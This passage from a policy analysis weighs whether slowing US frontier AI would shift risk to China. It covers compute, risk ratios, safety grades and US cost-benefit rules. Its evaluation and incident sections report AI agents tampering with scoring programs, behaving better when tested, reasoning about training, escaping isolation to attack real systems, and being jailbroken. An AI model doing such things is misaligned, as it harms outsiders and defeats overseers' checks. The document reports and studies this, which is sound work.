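The exponent of 0.5 is uncertain. With an exponent of 0.3, the American laboratory would be 1.5 times as fast as its rival, and with 0.7 it would be 2.4 times as fast. Whatever the exponent, it could match its rival's speed with 29% of its own compute, which is as much as its rival has. Parrack suggests that America could also use twice as much compute for research as China and devote the rest to safety, security and customers. By the square-root rule, its research would still be 1.4 times as fast as China's.

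Compute not used for research also has military and economic value. If the two countries' models were equally good, America could run about nine times as many copies. Parrack calculates that the ratio could rise to 17. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and America has 9. If each uses half a unit for research, they have 0.5 and 8.5 units left. This assumes that all American companies together use only half a unit for research. If four American companies each matched the whole Chinese effort, America would have 7 units left, and the ratio would still be 14.

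Parrack adds that pacing might slow development only a little. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might prevent some of these setbacks. Companies could also use the time to protect their models from theft. This is plausible for a modest slowdown, but the time saved would not make up for losing a year.

The American lead has stayed around seven or eight months since 2023, which is a problem for the argument. If American research were 1.9 times as fast and Chinese developers learned nothing from it, the lead would grow by more than five months every year. The compute advantage used to be smaller, which explains part of the discrepancy. For the rest, either extra compute speeds up research less than Parrack thinks, or Chinese developers have been making up the difference by learning from American ones.

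AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* supports both Parrack's reasoning and this objection. It argues that Chinese talent cannot easily replace compute, because researchers need compute to discover better methods. But it also says that companies and countries constantly take these methods from one another.

### How much of the lead would a rule use up?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated in 2025 what rules such as California's SB 53 would cost. He started from a tenfold American lead in compute. He put the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models for dangerous abilities, at about $5 million and $15 million. He assumed that similar tests would cost a large company $25 million and that training GPT-6 would cost $25–75 billion, so the tests would be about a thousandth of the total.

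People at AI companies told him that the full cost would be about ten times higher, or 1% of training costs, mostly because of complexity, staff and delay. He allowed another 1% for possible later rules, such as outside audits and location checks on chips:

10 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 9.8

A lead of 9.8 to one is hardly different from ten to one. Even if Alexander's estimate was ten times too low and the first set of rules added 10%, the lead would still be about nine to one. This is a strong argument against the claim that testing and disclosure rules would give China the lead.

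The calculation does not cover a long slowdown, because it assumes a company still trains the model it wanted and pays slightly more for it. A pacing rule would instead limit how much compute the company may use to improve its models, however much money it has. Alexander accepts that stronger rules might one day slow American AI substantially. He thinks the danger would be greatest if this happened after China had solved its chip shortage, probably in the 2030s.

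Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a rule of this kind. They estimate that if companies could use only 15% of their compute for improving capabilities from January 2027, this would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development, by about a year. In their example, a company without the rule uses 64% of its compute for this work. If Chinese developers made no such cut, the ten-to-one lead in compute for research would shrink to:

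10 × 15 ÷ 64 ≈ 2.3

The result is worse for individual companies. Parrack's 3.5-fold edge would disappear, leaving the American company with about 0.8 times as much compute for research as its Chinese rival. If the rival also used 64% of its compute to improve its models, the American company could keep up only if its cap were at least about 18%. Parrack's argument therefore supports substantial pacing, but a 15% cap is slightly too low.

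### Pooled compute, failed export controls and a lost lead

Parrack considers three ways the compute argument could fail. China might pool its compute while American companies remained divided, export controls might fail during the slowdown, or America might lose its lead by accident.

Even if China pooled all its compute, an American company with more than a ninth of the American total would have more. With a fifth of the total, the company would have 1.8 times as much compute as China and do research about 1.3 times as fast. That is a small lead for a company that is also slowing down and serving customers. But pooling would be hard for China, since competing firms would have to share chips and secrets and stop using some of their compute for their own products.

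Failed export controls would be more serious. If each country's compute stayed divided among its laboratories as it is now, the average American laboratory would lose its edge once the national ratio fell from nine to one to about 2.6 to one. Astral Codex Ten cites the Institute for Progress's projections of the compute each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and only about twice as much with large legal exports. The overall ratio would fall more slowly because these figures cover only added compute, but several years of large legal exports would remove the advantage that makes pacing feasible.

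The leading country could lose its lead by accident because nobody knows exactly how large it is. Suppose the American government believed the gap was eight months and planned a slowdown that would use up six of them. If the real gap was five months, China would be ahead before the slowdown ended. Frequent testing of Chinese models would reduce this risk, although it would miss models that Chinese developers had not released.

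America could respond by putting more compute back into research. If it was three months behind and its research really was 1.9 times as fast as China's, it would catch up in a little over three months. But Parrack's estimate applies when both sides have equally capable models. A country that had fallen behind would have less capable models to do research with, and this would matter more as AI contributed more to research.

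### How much do followers depend on the leader?

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that an American slowdown would also slow China, because China would have less to copy.

The best-documented form of copying is distillation, in which a developer uses a stronger model to help train its own. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by a Washington think tank, describes four ways to do this without stealing the stronger model's weights. The developer can have the stronger model write training examples, reveal its step-by-step reasoning, remove errors from a dataset, or grade the answers of the model in training.

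Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that these contained 150–400 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens to teach R1 by example. If the three companies split the Claude text equally, each would have 8 to 21 times that amount. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was collecting this text, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

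These companies clearly valued the outputs of the newest American models. But the amount of text is not a measure of how much it improved their own models. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. To measure the effect, researchers would have to train the same large model twice, once with the distilled data and once without it. CNAS notes that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that outsiders do not have the data or the original models. Epoch AI has tested some public distilled models and found clear gains on particular benchmarks.

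The pattern of Chinese strengths is ambiguous too. Chinese models do better on programming benchmarks than on abstract reasoning, perhaps because programming skill is easier to distil or because Chinese developers have focused on skills that customers will pay for.

The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that China's steady lag of a few months since early 2025 reflects the time between distilling a model and releasing a new one. It suggests that America's lead might be far larger than seven months without distillation. But other forms of diffusion, such as published papers and researchers changing jobs, could also produce a steady lag. The lag therefore suggests that followers depend on the leader, but it does not show that distillation is the main reason.

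Parrack's estimate of research speed gives a rough idea of how large the dependence might be. Suppose Chinese developers would advance at 53% (1 ÷ 1.9) of the American speed on their own, but keep pace by learning from the leader. The other 47% of their progress would then come from that learning. If America went at half speed and this contribution also halved, Chinese developers would advance at about 76% of their former speed. They would close an eight-month gap in about 30 months, rather than the 16 it would take at their former speed, and the leakage rate would be about −47%.

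That figure is an illustration, not a measurement. The real contribution is smaller if compute speeds up progress less than Parrack thinks. Any slowing would also come only after Chinese developers had learned what they could from existing American models.

Rules can also increase what followers learn. Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring companies to spend perhaps 25% of their compute on safety work and to publish nearly all the code and results from that work. Publication would discourage companies from passing off capabilities work as safety work. Chinese developers could also read the results, which might make their models safer, though some techniques for controlling a model also make it more useful.

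Chinese developers also depend on American chips, some of them smuggled. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026), a policy paper, says that federal prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. It also cites reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips, and that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in South-East Asian data centres. American export law covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. If American AI progress slowed, Chinese developers would have less to distil, but they would still have these chips. This form of dependence therefore cannot make leakage negative.

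### Is any lost lead dangerous?

Anthropic's paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the American government has tightened export controls and acted against distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China does not match a large American advance made in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the government has left loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China has put them to use more quickly in its economy and armed forces.

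The paper argues that the country with the best models gets the first chance to use them. If a Chinese laboratory had built something like Mythos Preview before an American one, the Chinese government could have used it to find and exploit flaws in American infrastructure. Anthropic also warns that a close race would press companies to release models without enough testing and make governments reluctant to regulate.

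This last point favours a large lead, but America could still use part of it for safety work, as Amodei suggests. Neither scenario includes an American slowdown, so the paper does not show what effect one would have. Anthropic stands to gain from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, although the government's own tests support its claim that American models are ahead.

Others think a lost lead could be permanent. Chris Brose, president of the defence technology company Anduril, argues that America could always have caught up with Soviet missiles by building more of its own, but that a country with better AI can use it to build still better AI (quoted in Thiessen 2026, *The AI danger that matters most?*). A rival might then never catch up.

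So far, China's experience suggests otherwise. China has been behind since at least 2023 and has much less compute, yet it has stayed within months of the leader. Self-improving AI, the exception that Arbel and Tokson allow, could change that, but it would also make rushing toward systems that could escape control more dangerous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". The harm from losing the lead would depend on which capabilities China led in and for how long, and on the other things a country needs to turn a better model into military power, such as factories, energy and allies.

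### Did users switch when Claude Fable 5 was unavailable?

On 12 June, the United States barred foreign use of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 three days earlier, and the suspension lasted until 1 July, according to *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026). This was a small test of displacement, because if customers switch to rivals quickly, use of Chinese models should have risen during those weeks.

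No published usage figures appear to show customers moving to Chinese models while Fable 5 was unavailable. This is weak evidence against displacement, because the interruption lasted less than three weeks and a business needs time to test a new model and adapt its software. Customers could also use other American models, such as Anthropic's own Opus 4.8. Kimi K3, the closest Chinese substitute, came out 15 days after access to Fable 5 returned. Services such as OpenRouter, which pass customers' requests to many models, could provide better evidence. Their records might show whether former Fable 5 users turned to Chinese models more than other customers did, and whether they later came back.

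One company did turn to a Chinese model that summer, but because of a safeguard on American models rather than a delay in releasing them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's security team tried to use leading American models to reconstruct the attack, but they refused to help. The team then installed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines, as Cain recounts.

Hugging Face's choice probably did little to speed up Chinese AI, since anyone can download GLM-5.2 for free. Paying customers would help Z.ai more, but perhaps not much while chips are scarce. Anthropic reports that leading Chinese laboratories say compute is one of the main constraints on their progress.

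## Would development be less safe where it went?

Frontier progress that leaks abroad adds risk in proportion to the risk ratio, which is the danger of a month of progress abroad divided by the danger of a month of progress at home.

People often guess the ratio by comparing countries' laws, which can mislead because laws don't measure what developers do or what happens as a result. A company can be careful even where rules are weak, and strict rules can cover the wrong dangers, so a careless company can comply with them.

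### Three components of the risk

Developers may lose control of a model, by accident or because it pursues goals they did not intend. Criminals, terrorists or hostile governments may misuse a model, which is easier if they can download its weights. Whoever controls the most capable AI may use it to dominate other people, even if it works as intended.

The overall risk ratio is an average of the ratios for these components, weighted by how much each contributes to the risk at home. Suppose loss of control makes up 60% of the risk from American development, misuse 30% and abuse of power 10%. If progress in China is equally risky for loss of control, three times as risky for misuse and twice as risky for abuse of power, then:

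risk ratio = (0.6 × 1) + (0.3 × 3) + (0.1 × 2) = 1.7

These numbers are made up, but they show why two people can agree about Chinese developers and still disagree about the ratio. Someone who worries mainly about misuse will get a higher ratio than someone who worries mainly about loss of control.

### What the law requires

| Jurisdiction | Main binding rules for advanced models | Coverage of catastrophic risk |
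|---|---|---|
| China | Security assessment and registration before a public release | Limited, as most of the required tests concern content |
| United States | No general federal law, but California, New York and Illinois have laws on safety plans and incident reports | Direct, but developers largely choose their own safeguards |
| European Union | Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | Direct |
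| United Arab Emirates | No law specific to frontier models | Indirect, through conditions on American chip exports |

None of these rules limits how fast a company may develop AI. The EU's rules are the most demanding on catastrophic risk. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, which is $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

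China checks models before release, which no American state does. But most of the 31 risks that a national standard lists for testing concern political content, discrimination, business ethics and privacy. The rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the Chinese public. A laboratory could therefore run a dangerous model internally without any assessment, even though it might first lose control of the model during internal use.

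Governments also have powers that are not obvious from their written laws. China undid the sale of Manus after the company had moved to Singapore, and the United States used export controls to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. In the United Arab Emirates, the technology group G42 has published its own safety framework. Its American chip licences come with security and reporting conditions, but these mainly protect the chips and do little to make the models safer.

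### How do developers' safety practices compare?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, grades AI companies twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* of July 2026, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They used evidence up to 3 June from public documents, test results and the companies' answers to a questionnaire.

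| Company | Based in | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | C | 2.01 | C+ | D |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | F | F |
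| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The law a company is subject to is a poor guide to its practices. Mistral came last although it is based in the EU, which has the strictest rules. Anthropic and xAI are subject to the same Californian law, yet their scores are two points apart, almost twice the gap between the average American company (1.78, counting Google DeepMind) and the average Chinese one (0.74).

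The scores don't give a risk ratio, because a company with half the score is not necessarily twice as dangerous. They also depend heavily on disclosure. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and Alibaba and DeepSeek did not return the questionnaire. But none of the three Chinese companies has published a full safety framework, and the panel thought the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than their own efforts.

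American safety practice is also getting worse in one respect. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach dangerous thresholds, and some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as the erosion of a voluntary system before governments have built a lasting replacement. Less careful American practice lowers the risk ratio, but only by making development in America more dangerous.

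Some safety work in China takes place outside the companies in the index. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that follows the field, found in its 2025 report on AI safety in China that the output of frontier safety papers had more than doubled in a year. It also helped the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, write a framework for managing frontier risks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests models for some of the dangers that worry Western researchers most, such as agents that copy themselves to escape or that change for the worse as they expand their own memory and tools. This work shows that Chinese researchers understand the problem, but not that DeepSeek or Moonshot acts on their findings.

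### Do Chinese models behave worse?

Tests of the models themselves depend less on what companies choose to publish. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and that each model attempts every variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

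| Model | Developer's country | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | United States | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | United States | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | United States | 8.0–19.5% |
| Four open-weight models, including Chinese ones | China and United States | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | United States | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | United States | 62.8% |

The open-weight models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot and the American chipmaker Nvidia were among those that cheated most often, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The Chinese models cheated at least four times as often as Claude Fable 5.2, but less often than Grok 4.7.

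The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on the choice of companies. The cheating rate would fall to 0.3 times its previous level if a Chinese model that cheats in 16.6% of runs replaced Grok 4.7, but rise to 55 times its previous level if one that cheats in 44.1% replaced GPT-6.2 Astra. An American rule would hold back the developers with the best-behaved agents if it mainly slowed OpenAI and Anthropic, but not if it mainly slowed xAI.

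Cheating on a storage task is also much less serious than a catastrophe. The estimates are imprecise, with a plausible range for Opus 5.5 of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself, but it sells private tests to AI developers.

Another difficulty is that models may behave better when they notice a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which the blogger calls tentative, that added one line telling the model the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely changed. American models' low scores may therefore partly reflect their ability to recognise tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost never noticing tests to nearly matching American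 models within a few months.

Apollo Research found a subtler warning sign in Z.ai's GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, October 2026) reports that, in transcripts of routine tests, the model occasionally considered how its actions might shape later training, although nothing in the task mentioned training. For example, it reasoned that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely in future models.

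A model with bad goals would need to reason about what training might reinforce in order to fake good behaviour and keep those goals. GLM-5.3 reasoned this way, but it seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman suspect that the habit came from rewarding high scores in training, a method American developers also use. OpenAI has since reported the same kind of reasoning in one of its internal models, which sometimes considered what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway. The finding is a reason to worry about advanced models in general, but it is not evidence that Chinese ones are worse.

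### Misuse and open weights

Chinese developers look clearly worse on misuse. In September 2025, CAISI tested a version of DeepSeek's R1 with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. It complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

A year later, Anthropic's researchers tested GLM-5.3, which can build complete cyberattacks on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, but CAISI, which is not a competitor, called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

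Open weights matter more than these percentages. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for attacks, block users and repair its safeguards. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the model. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. When a Chinese developer reaches a similar level and publishes the weights, attackers can use that model to find such flaws too.

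Open-weight models are catching up with closed ones within months. AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, tests how well AI models can attack simulated company networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model, whose weights came out in November, did about as well on three new networks as Anthropic's, which was released in June. In July, AISI had estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on such tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

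Chinese developers have taken some precautions. Z.ai planned to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, but that is little time to fix vulnerable software around the world. Moonshot said that it had reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks before publishing it, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), but AISI's results suggest that the model still had considerable ability.

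The danger comes from open weights rather than from China as such. In Gray Swan's test of hidden malicious instructions, 15 different attacks had a 94.3% chance of hijacking Nvidia's open-weight model at least once, compared with 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 2.3% for the best Gemini model. If American companies published more of their best models, as Bessent wants, the misuse ratio would fall because American development would be more dangerous.

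Closed models are not secure either. In Gray Swan's tests, 2.9% of single attempts to get help with biological weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once. However, OpenAI can notice and ban such a user, which is impossible when the model runs on the attacker's own machines.

### The 2026 incidents as evidence about America

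The best-documented cases of AI agents attacking real systems without permission involve American models. In the July attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages. In August, OpenAI and AISI disclosed more escapes on the same day. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one agent had invented identities to plant malware and another had broken into a real website. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) notes that the agents in the British tests ran on models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

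AISI then studied the behaviour in simulations that could not harm real systems. It gave GPT-6 Astra an ordinary cybersecurity test and switched off the filters that normally block attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside the test more often than two earlier OpenAI models did.

After these incidents, we can't assume that AI progress in America is nearly safe. That matters for the ratio, because the higher the risk at home, the smaller the same risk abroad is by comparison. But we can infer little from the incidents about China. American models attempt harder attacks partly because they are more capable, and their developers and AISI looked for failures and published them. A Chinese laboratory that tested less would find fewer failures.

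Chinese models show signs of similar tendencies. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 broke instructions and cheated to get correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). A Chinese developer running a thousand such agents might well have had an incident like OpenAI's.

### Who would hold the power?

Many supporters of an American lead care less about accidents than about what the Chinese government would do with superior AI. China is a one-party state with extensive censorship and surveillance, and its leaders claim Taiwan. AI could help them control their population more completely and pressure other countries. American elections, courts and newspapers limit what the American government could do with the same systems.

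But such limits can fail. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all gone back on their bans on military use. A small group in an American company or government could also use AI to seize power.

No test can settle this part of the ratio. It depends on political judgement, on which country is ahead, and on how much progress each makes. The argument also applies only to some destinations. For example, if work moved from California to London or Paris, few people would fear the British or French government more than the American one.

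### Why the ratio could be well above one

Suppose a rule slows OpenAI and Anthropic, and the extra progress abroad happens at Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Development would then move from companies that keep their best models on their own servers to companies that publish theirs, and from companies graded C for risk assessment to companies graded F (the index does not cover Moonshot). Chinese developers are short of compute, so they have less to spare for safety research. Outsiders would also be less likely to learn of an accident. Anyone who also fears Chinese power would put the ratio higher. On these assumptions, a ratio of three or more is reasonable.

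### Why it could be near or below one

Loss of control may be most likely in America, where developers run the most capable models on the most chips. American companies have more compute, so they can run larger swarms of agents and automate more of their research. A follower mostly repeats the leader's steps and can learn from the leader's accidents and published safety methods. The rest of the world has also had some months to prepare for models of that strength. A month of progress in China could therefore be less dangerous than the month of American progress it replaces.

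This advantage lasts only while China is behind. If an American slowdown let Chinese developers reach the frontier, they would be the first to face its dangers, with weaker safety practices than OpenAI or Anthropic. The ratio could therefore be below one for a short slowdown and above one for a long slowdown.

### A defensible range

Nobody has measured the risk ratio, and the available scores can't be converted into one. For leakage from America to China, a rough judgement might put the ratio for loss of control between 0.5 and 2. It would be near 0.5 if being behind made development safer, and near 2 if weaker safety practices mattered more. For misuse, 1 to 5 seems reasonable. The ratio would be near 1 if American open-weight models soon offered attackers the same help anyway, and near 5 if Chinese weights were their main source of help. The 5 is a guess, since a model that obeys 12 times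 as many malicious requests does not cause 12 times as many disasters.

If loss of control makes up 60% of the domestic risk and misuse the other 40%, the combined ratio is between 0.7 and 3.2. This range leaves out abuse of power, because any number for it would mainly reflect the analyst's politics. An analyst who includes it should state the assumption separately so that readers can substitute their own.

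For Europe, a ratio of about one is a sensible starting point, though Mistral's grade is a reason to test higher values. If an American company moved to the Emirates with its staff and safety practices, the ratio for accidents would also start near one, but the company's models might be easier to steal and would depend on the goodwill of an unelected government.

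## Do the rules of cost-benefit analysis let an agency count risk abroad?

An American agency may count the risk from foreign AI development, and usually it should. Under current guidance, agencies focus on losses to people in the United States, and a laboratory in Beijing could cause such losses as easily as one in California.

Whose losses count is a separate question from where the danger starts, though people often confuse the two. If an engineered virus escaped from a foreign laboratory and killed people in Ohio, their deaths would be domestic losses. An analyst would be wrong to leave them out even under the narrowest standard, which counts only domestic losses.

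Suppose a rule lowers the chance of a catastrophe starting in America by 10 in 100,000 and raises the chance of one starting abroad by 4 in 100,000. If both would kill the same people, leakage cancels 40% of the benefit, whether the analyst counts only Americans or everyone. But the world has about 24 times as many people as the United States, so counting everyone could make the remaining benefit up to 24 times as large. That difference can determine whether the rule is worth its cost.

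This doesn't hold if the two catastrophes would harm different people. For someone who fears that a hostile government would use AI against American power grids, leakage cancels more of the benefit when only American losses count.

### What American guidance requires

In Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to analyse the costs and benefits of the rules they write. Congress, which would have to pass the pacing law that Amodei wants, is not bound by the circular, but an agency writing rules to implement such a law would normally have to follow it.

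In the original 2003 version, OMB asked agencies to consider important countervailing risks, such as light trucks becoming less safe under a fuel-economy standard. Agencies may skip side effects that are minor or highly speculative, but they should give priority to any that could change which option comes out best, as leakage clearly could.

OMB also wanted the same standard of evidence for side effects as for a rule's main benefits. An agency that accepts a rough guess about the danger from American laboratories can't demand proof about the danger from Chinese ones. If it can't put a value on an effect, it can calculate how large the effect would have to be to reverse the analysis's conclusion. For rules with annual effects of $1 billion or more, which would almost certainly include a pacing rule, OMB requires a formal analysis of uncertainty.

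The 2003 text covers other countries only briefly. The main analysis covers US citizens and residents, and agencies report effects abroad separately. This wording caused some confusion. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Releases Final Guidance to Improve Regulatory Analysis* (2023) pointed out that events abroad can harm people who live in America, and that some Americans live abroad.

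OMB's revised *Circular A-4* (2023) was clearer. It told agencies to include important effects on Americans even when these arise through foreign companies. It also told them to count policy changes that a rule provokes abroad, which OMB thought especially likely when the rule concerns a global public good. For AI, these would include a Chinese decision either to race ahead or to slow down.

Agencies could also include foreigners' losses in the main analysis in some cases, for example if doing so might encourage other countries to cooperate. But an agency that counted the lives a rule saves abroad would generally also have to count the rule's costs to people abroad.

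| | 2003 circular | 2023 circular |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | US citizens and residents | Usually US citizens and residents, sometimes everyone |
| Responses by foreign governments | No specific guidance | Count them if they affect Americans |
| Name for harmful side effects | Countervailing risks | Additional costs |
| Standard discount rates | 3% and 7% a year | 2% a year, lower for the distant future |

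The new version was in effect only briefly. It applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025 (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). President Trump then issued a deregulation order telling OMB to revoke it and restore the 2003 text, which OMB did in February 2025. The same order requires agencies to identify ten existing regulations to eliminate for each new one, which would be a further obstacle for an AI rule.

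OMB does not appear to have replaced the 2003 circular since then. The White House still required cost-benefit analysis in November 2026, when two analysts at the Tax Law Center asked it to exempt tax rules, according to *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck 2026).

The return to the old text removed the passage on considering foreign governments' responses, but an agency can still count a response that endangers Americans, because that is an effect on Americans. Both versions call for comparing the rule with a forecast of the world without it, so the agency would count only the progress abroad that the rule adds.

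### The dispute over the social cost of carbon

The choice of whose losses to count has made a large difference in climate policy. The social cost of carbon estimates, in dollars, the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. GAO's *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by the auditing office of the US Congress, compares the Obama administration's version, which counted damage around the world, with the first Trump administration's, which counted only damage inside the United States.

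For emissions in 2020, GAO put the global figure at $50 a tonne and the domestic one at $7, both in 2018 dollars and at a discount rate of 3%. If a rule costs $200 million and prevents 10 million tonnes of emissions, its benefits are $500 million by the first figure and $70 million by the second. Its benefits exceed its costs only when the agency uses the global figure, although the rule has the same effect on the climate either way.

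The discount rate, which reduces the value of future losses, can widen the gap further. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) analyzed repealing a power-plant rule, it cut the figure from $45 to as little as $1 by counting only domestic damage and using a higher discount rate, according to Senator Whitehouse's office (2020). Discounting would matter less for AI if the feared catastrophe is a few years away. A loss ten years from now keeps about half its value at a 7% rate and three-quarters at 3%, while a loss a century away keeps almost none at 7%.

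The domestic figure also had a technical problem. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump Administration Didn’t Use Best Available Science* reports that the National Academies of Sciences criticised the EPA's method because the models it used were not designed to estimate damage to one country. OMB later justified using global figures on similar grounds, saying that the available models left out much of the harm to Americans.

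The Congressional Research Service (2025) summarises two arguments for the global figure. Damage abroad can spill over to Americans, and a country that counts the harm it does to others may persuade them to count the harm they do to it. Critics doubt that other countries would fully reciprocate and think federal agencies should focus on domestic effects. The second argument also applies to pacing, because an American slowdown is worth more to Americans if China follows it.

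Judges have tended to accept the global figure when an agency explained it. In *Zero Zone v. Department of Energy* (2016), a federal appeals court upheld its use in a rule on commercial refrigerators, despite manufacturers' objection that the department had compared global benefits with national costs. In 2020, a federal court in California rejected a domestic figure for methane that the government had used to justify repealing a rule on gas leaks.

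Under Presidents Obama and Biden, official estimates of climate damage ranged from $42 to $190 a tonne, according to The Daily Climate's *Trump White House tells agencies to ignore climate costs when writing rules*. In May 2025 the government largely abandoned them. Clark (2025), then acting head of the White House's regulatory office, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* to consider greenhouse gases only as far as the law requires, and to count only domestic effects unless the law requires more. He also told agencies that must estimate emissions not to put a dollar value on the damage, because he considered the uncertainties too great. The next month the EPA proposed repealing limits on power plants' carbon emissions without valuing the climate damage, according to *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor* (Chemnick, 2025).

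An agency could also leave out AI catastrophes as too uncertain. But to be consistent, it would then have to leave out leakage too, because the catastrophes that a rule makes more likely abroad are as uncertain as the ones it makes less likely at home.

### British and European guidance

British officials follow the Treasury's *Green Book*, which is based on value to UK society. They must also ask whether a policy creates something new or displaces it from elsewhere. The *Green Book* uses "leakage" to mean benefits that go to people outside the group or area a policy is meant to help, so a British analysis might need another name for AI development that shifts abroad.

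In its *Better Regulation* guidelines, the European Commission asks officials to consider effects on competitiveness, trade and countries outside the EU. Before it proposed its carbon border charge in 2021, the Commission also estimated leakage by modelling how much production and how many emissions would shift abroad under several designs.

OMB and the European Commission (2008) reviewed each other's guidance as part of a transatlantic trade dialogue. They admitted that Circular A-4 "does not offer clear guidance" on the effects of American rules on international trade and investment. *OMB and EU Discuss Regulation and International Trade*, by the Center for Effective Government, quotes this passage. The Center, a watchdog group, worried that requiring studies of these effects would delay regulation. This is a fair concern for AI, since an agency might never act if it first had to determine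 how China would respond.

### How the EPA counted land cleared abroad

The American biofuel programme is probably the best precedent for counting a domestic rule's effects in other countries. In 2007 Congress required fuel companies to use more biofuel and set minimum cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Corn ethanol from new facilities had to cause at least 20% fewer emissions than gasoline. Congress told the EPA to include significant indirect emissions, such as those from changes in land use.

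Ethanol plants buy American corn, which raises its price and leaves less for export. Farmers elsewhere then plant more, and some clear forest or grassland, which releases carbon. In the terms used for AI, this is displacement.

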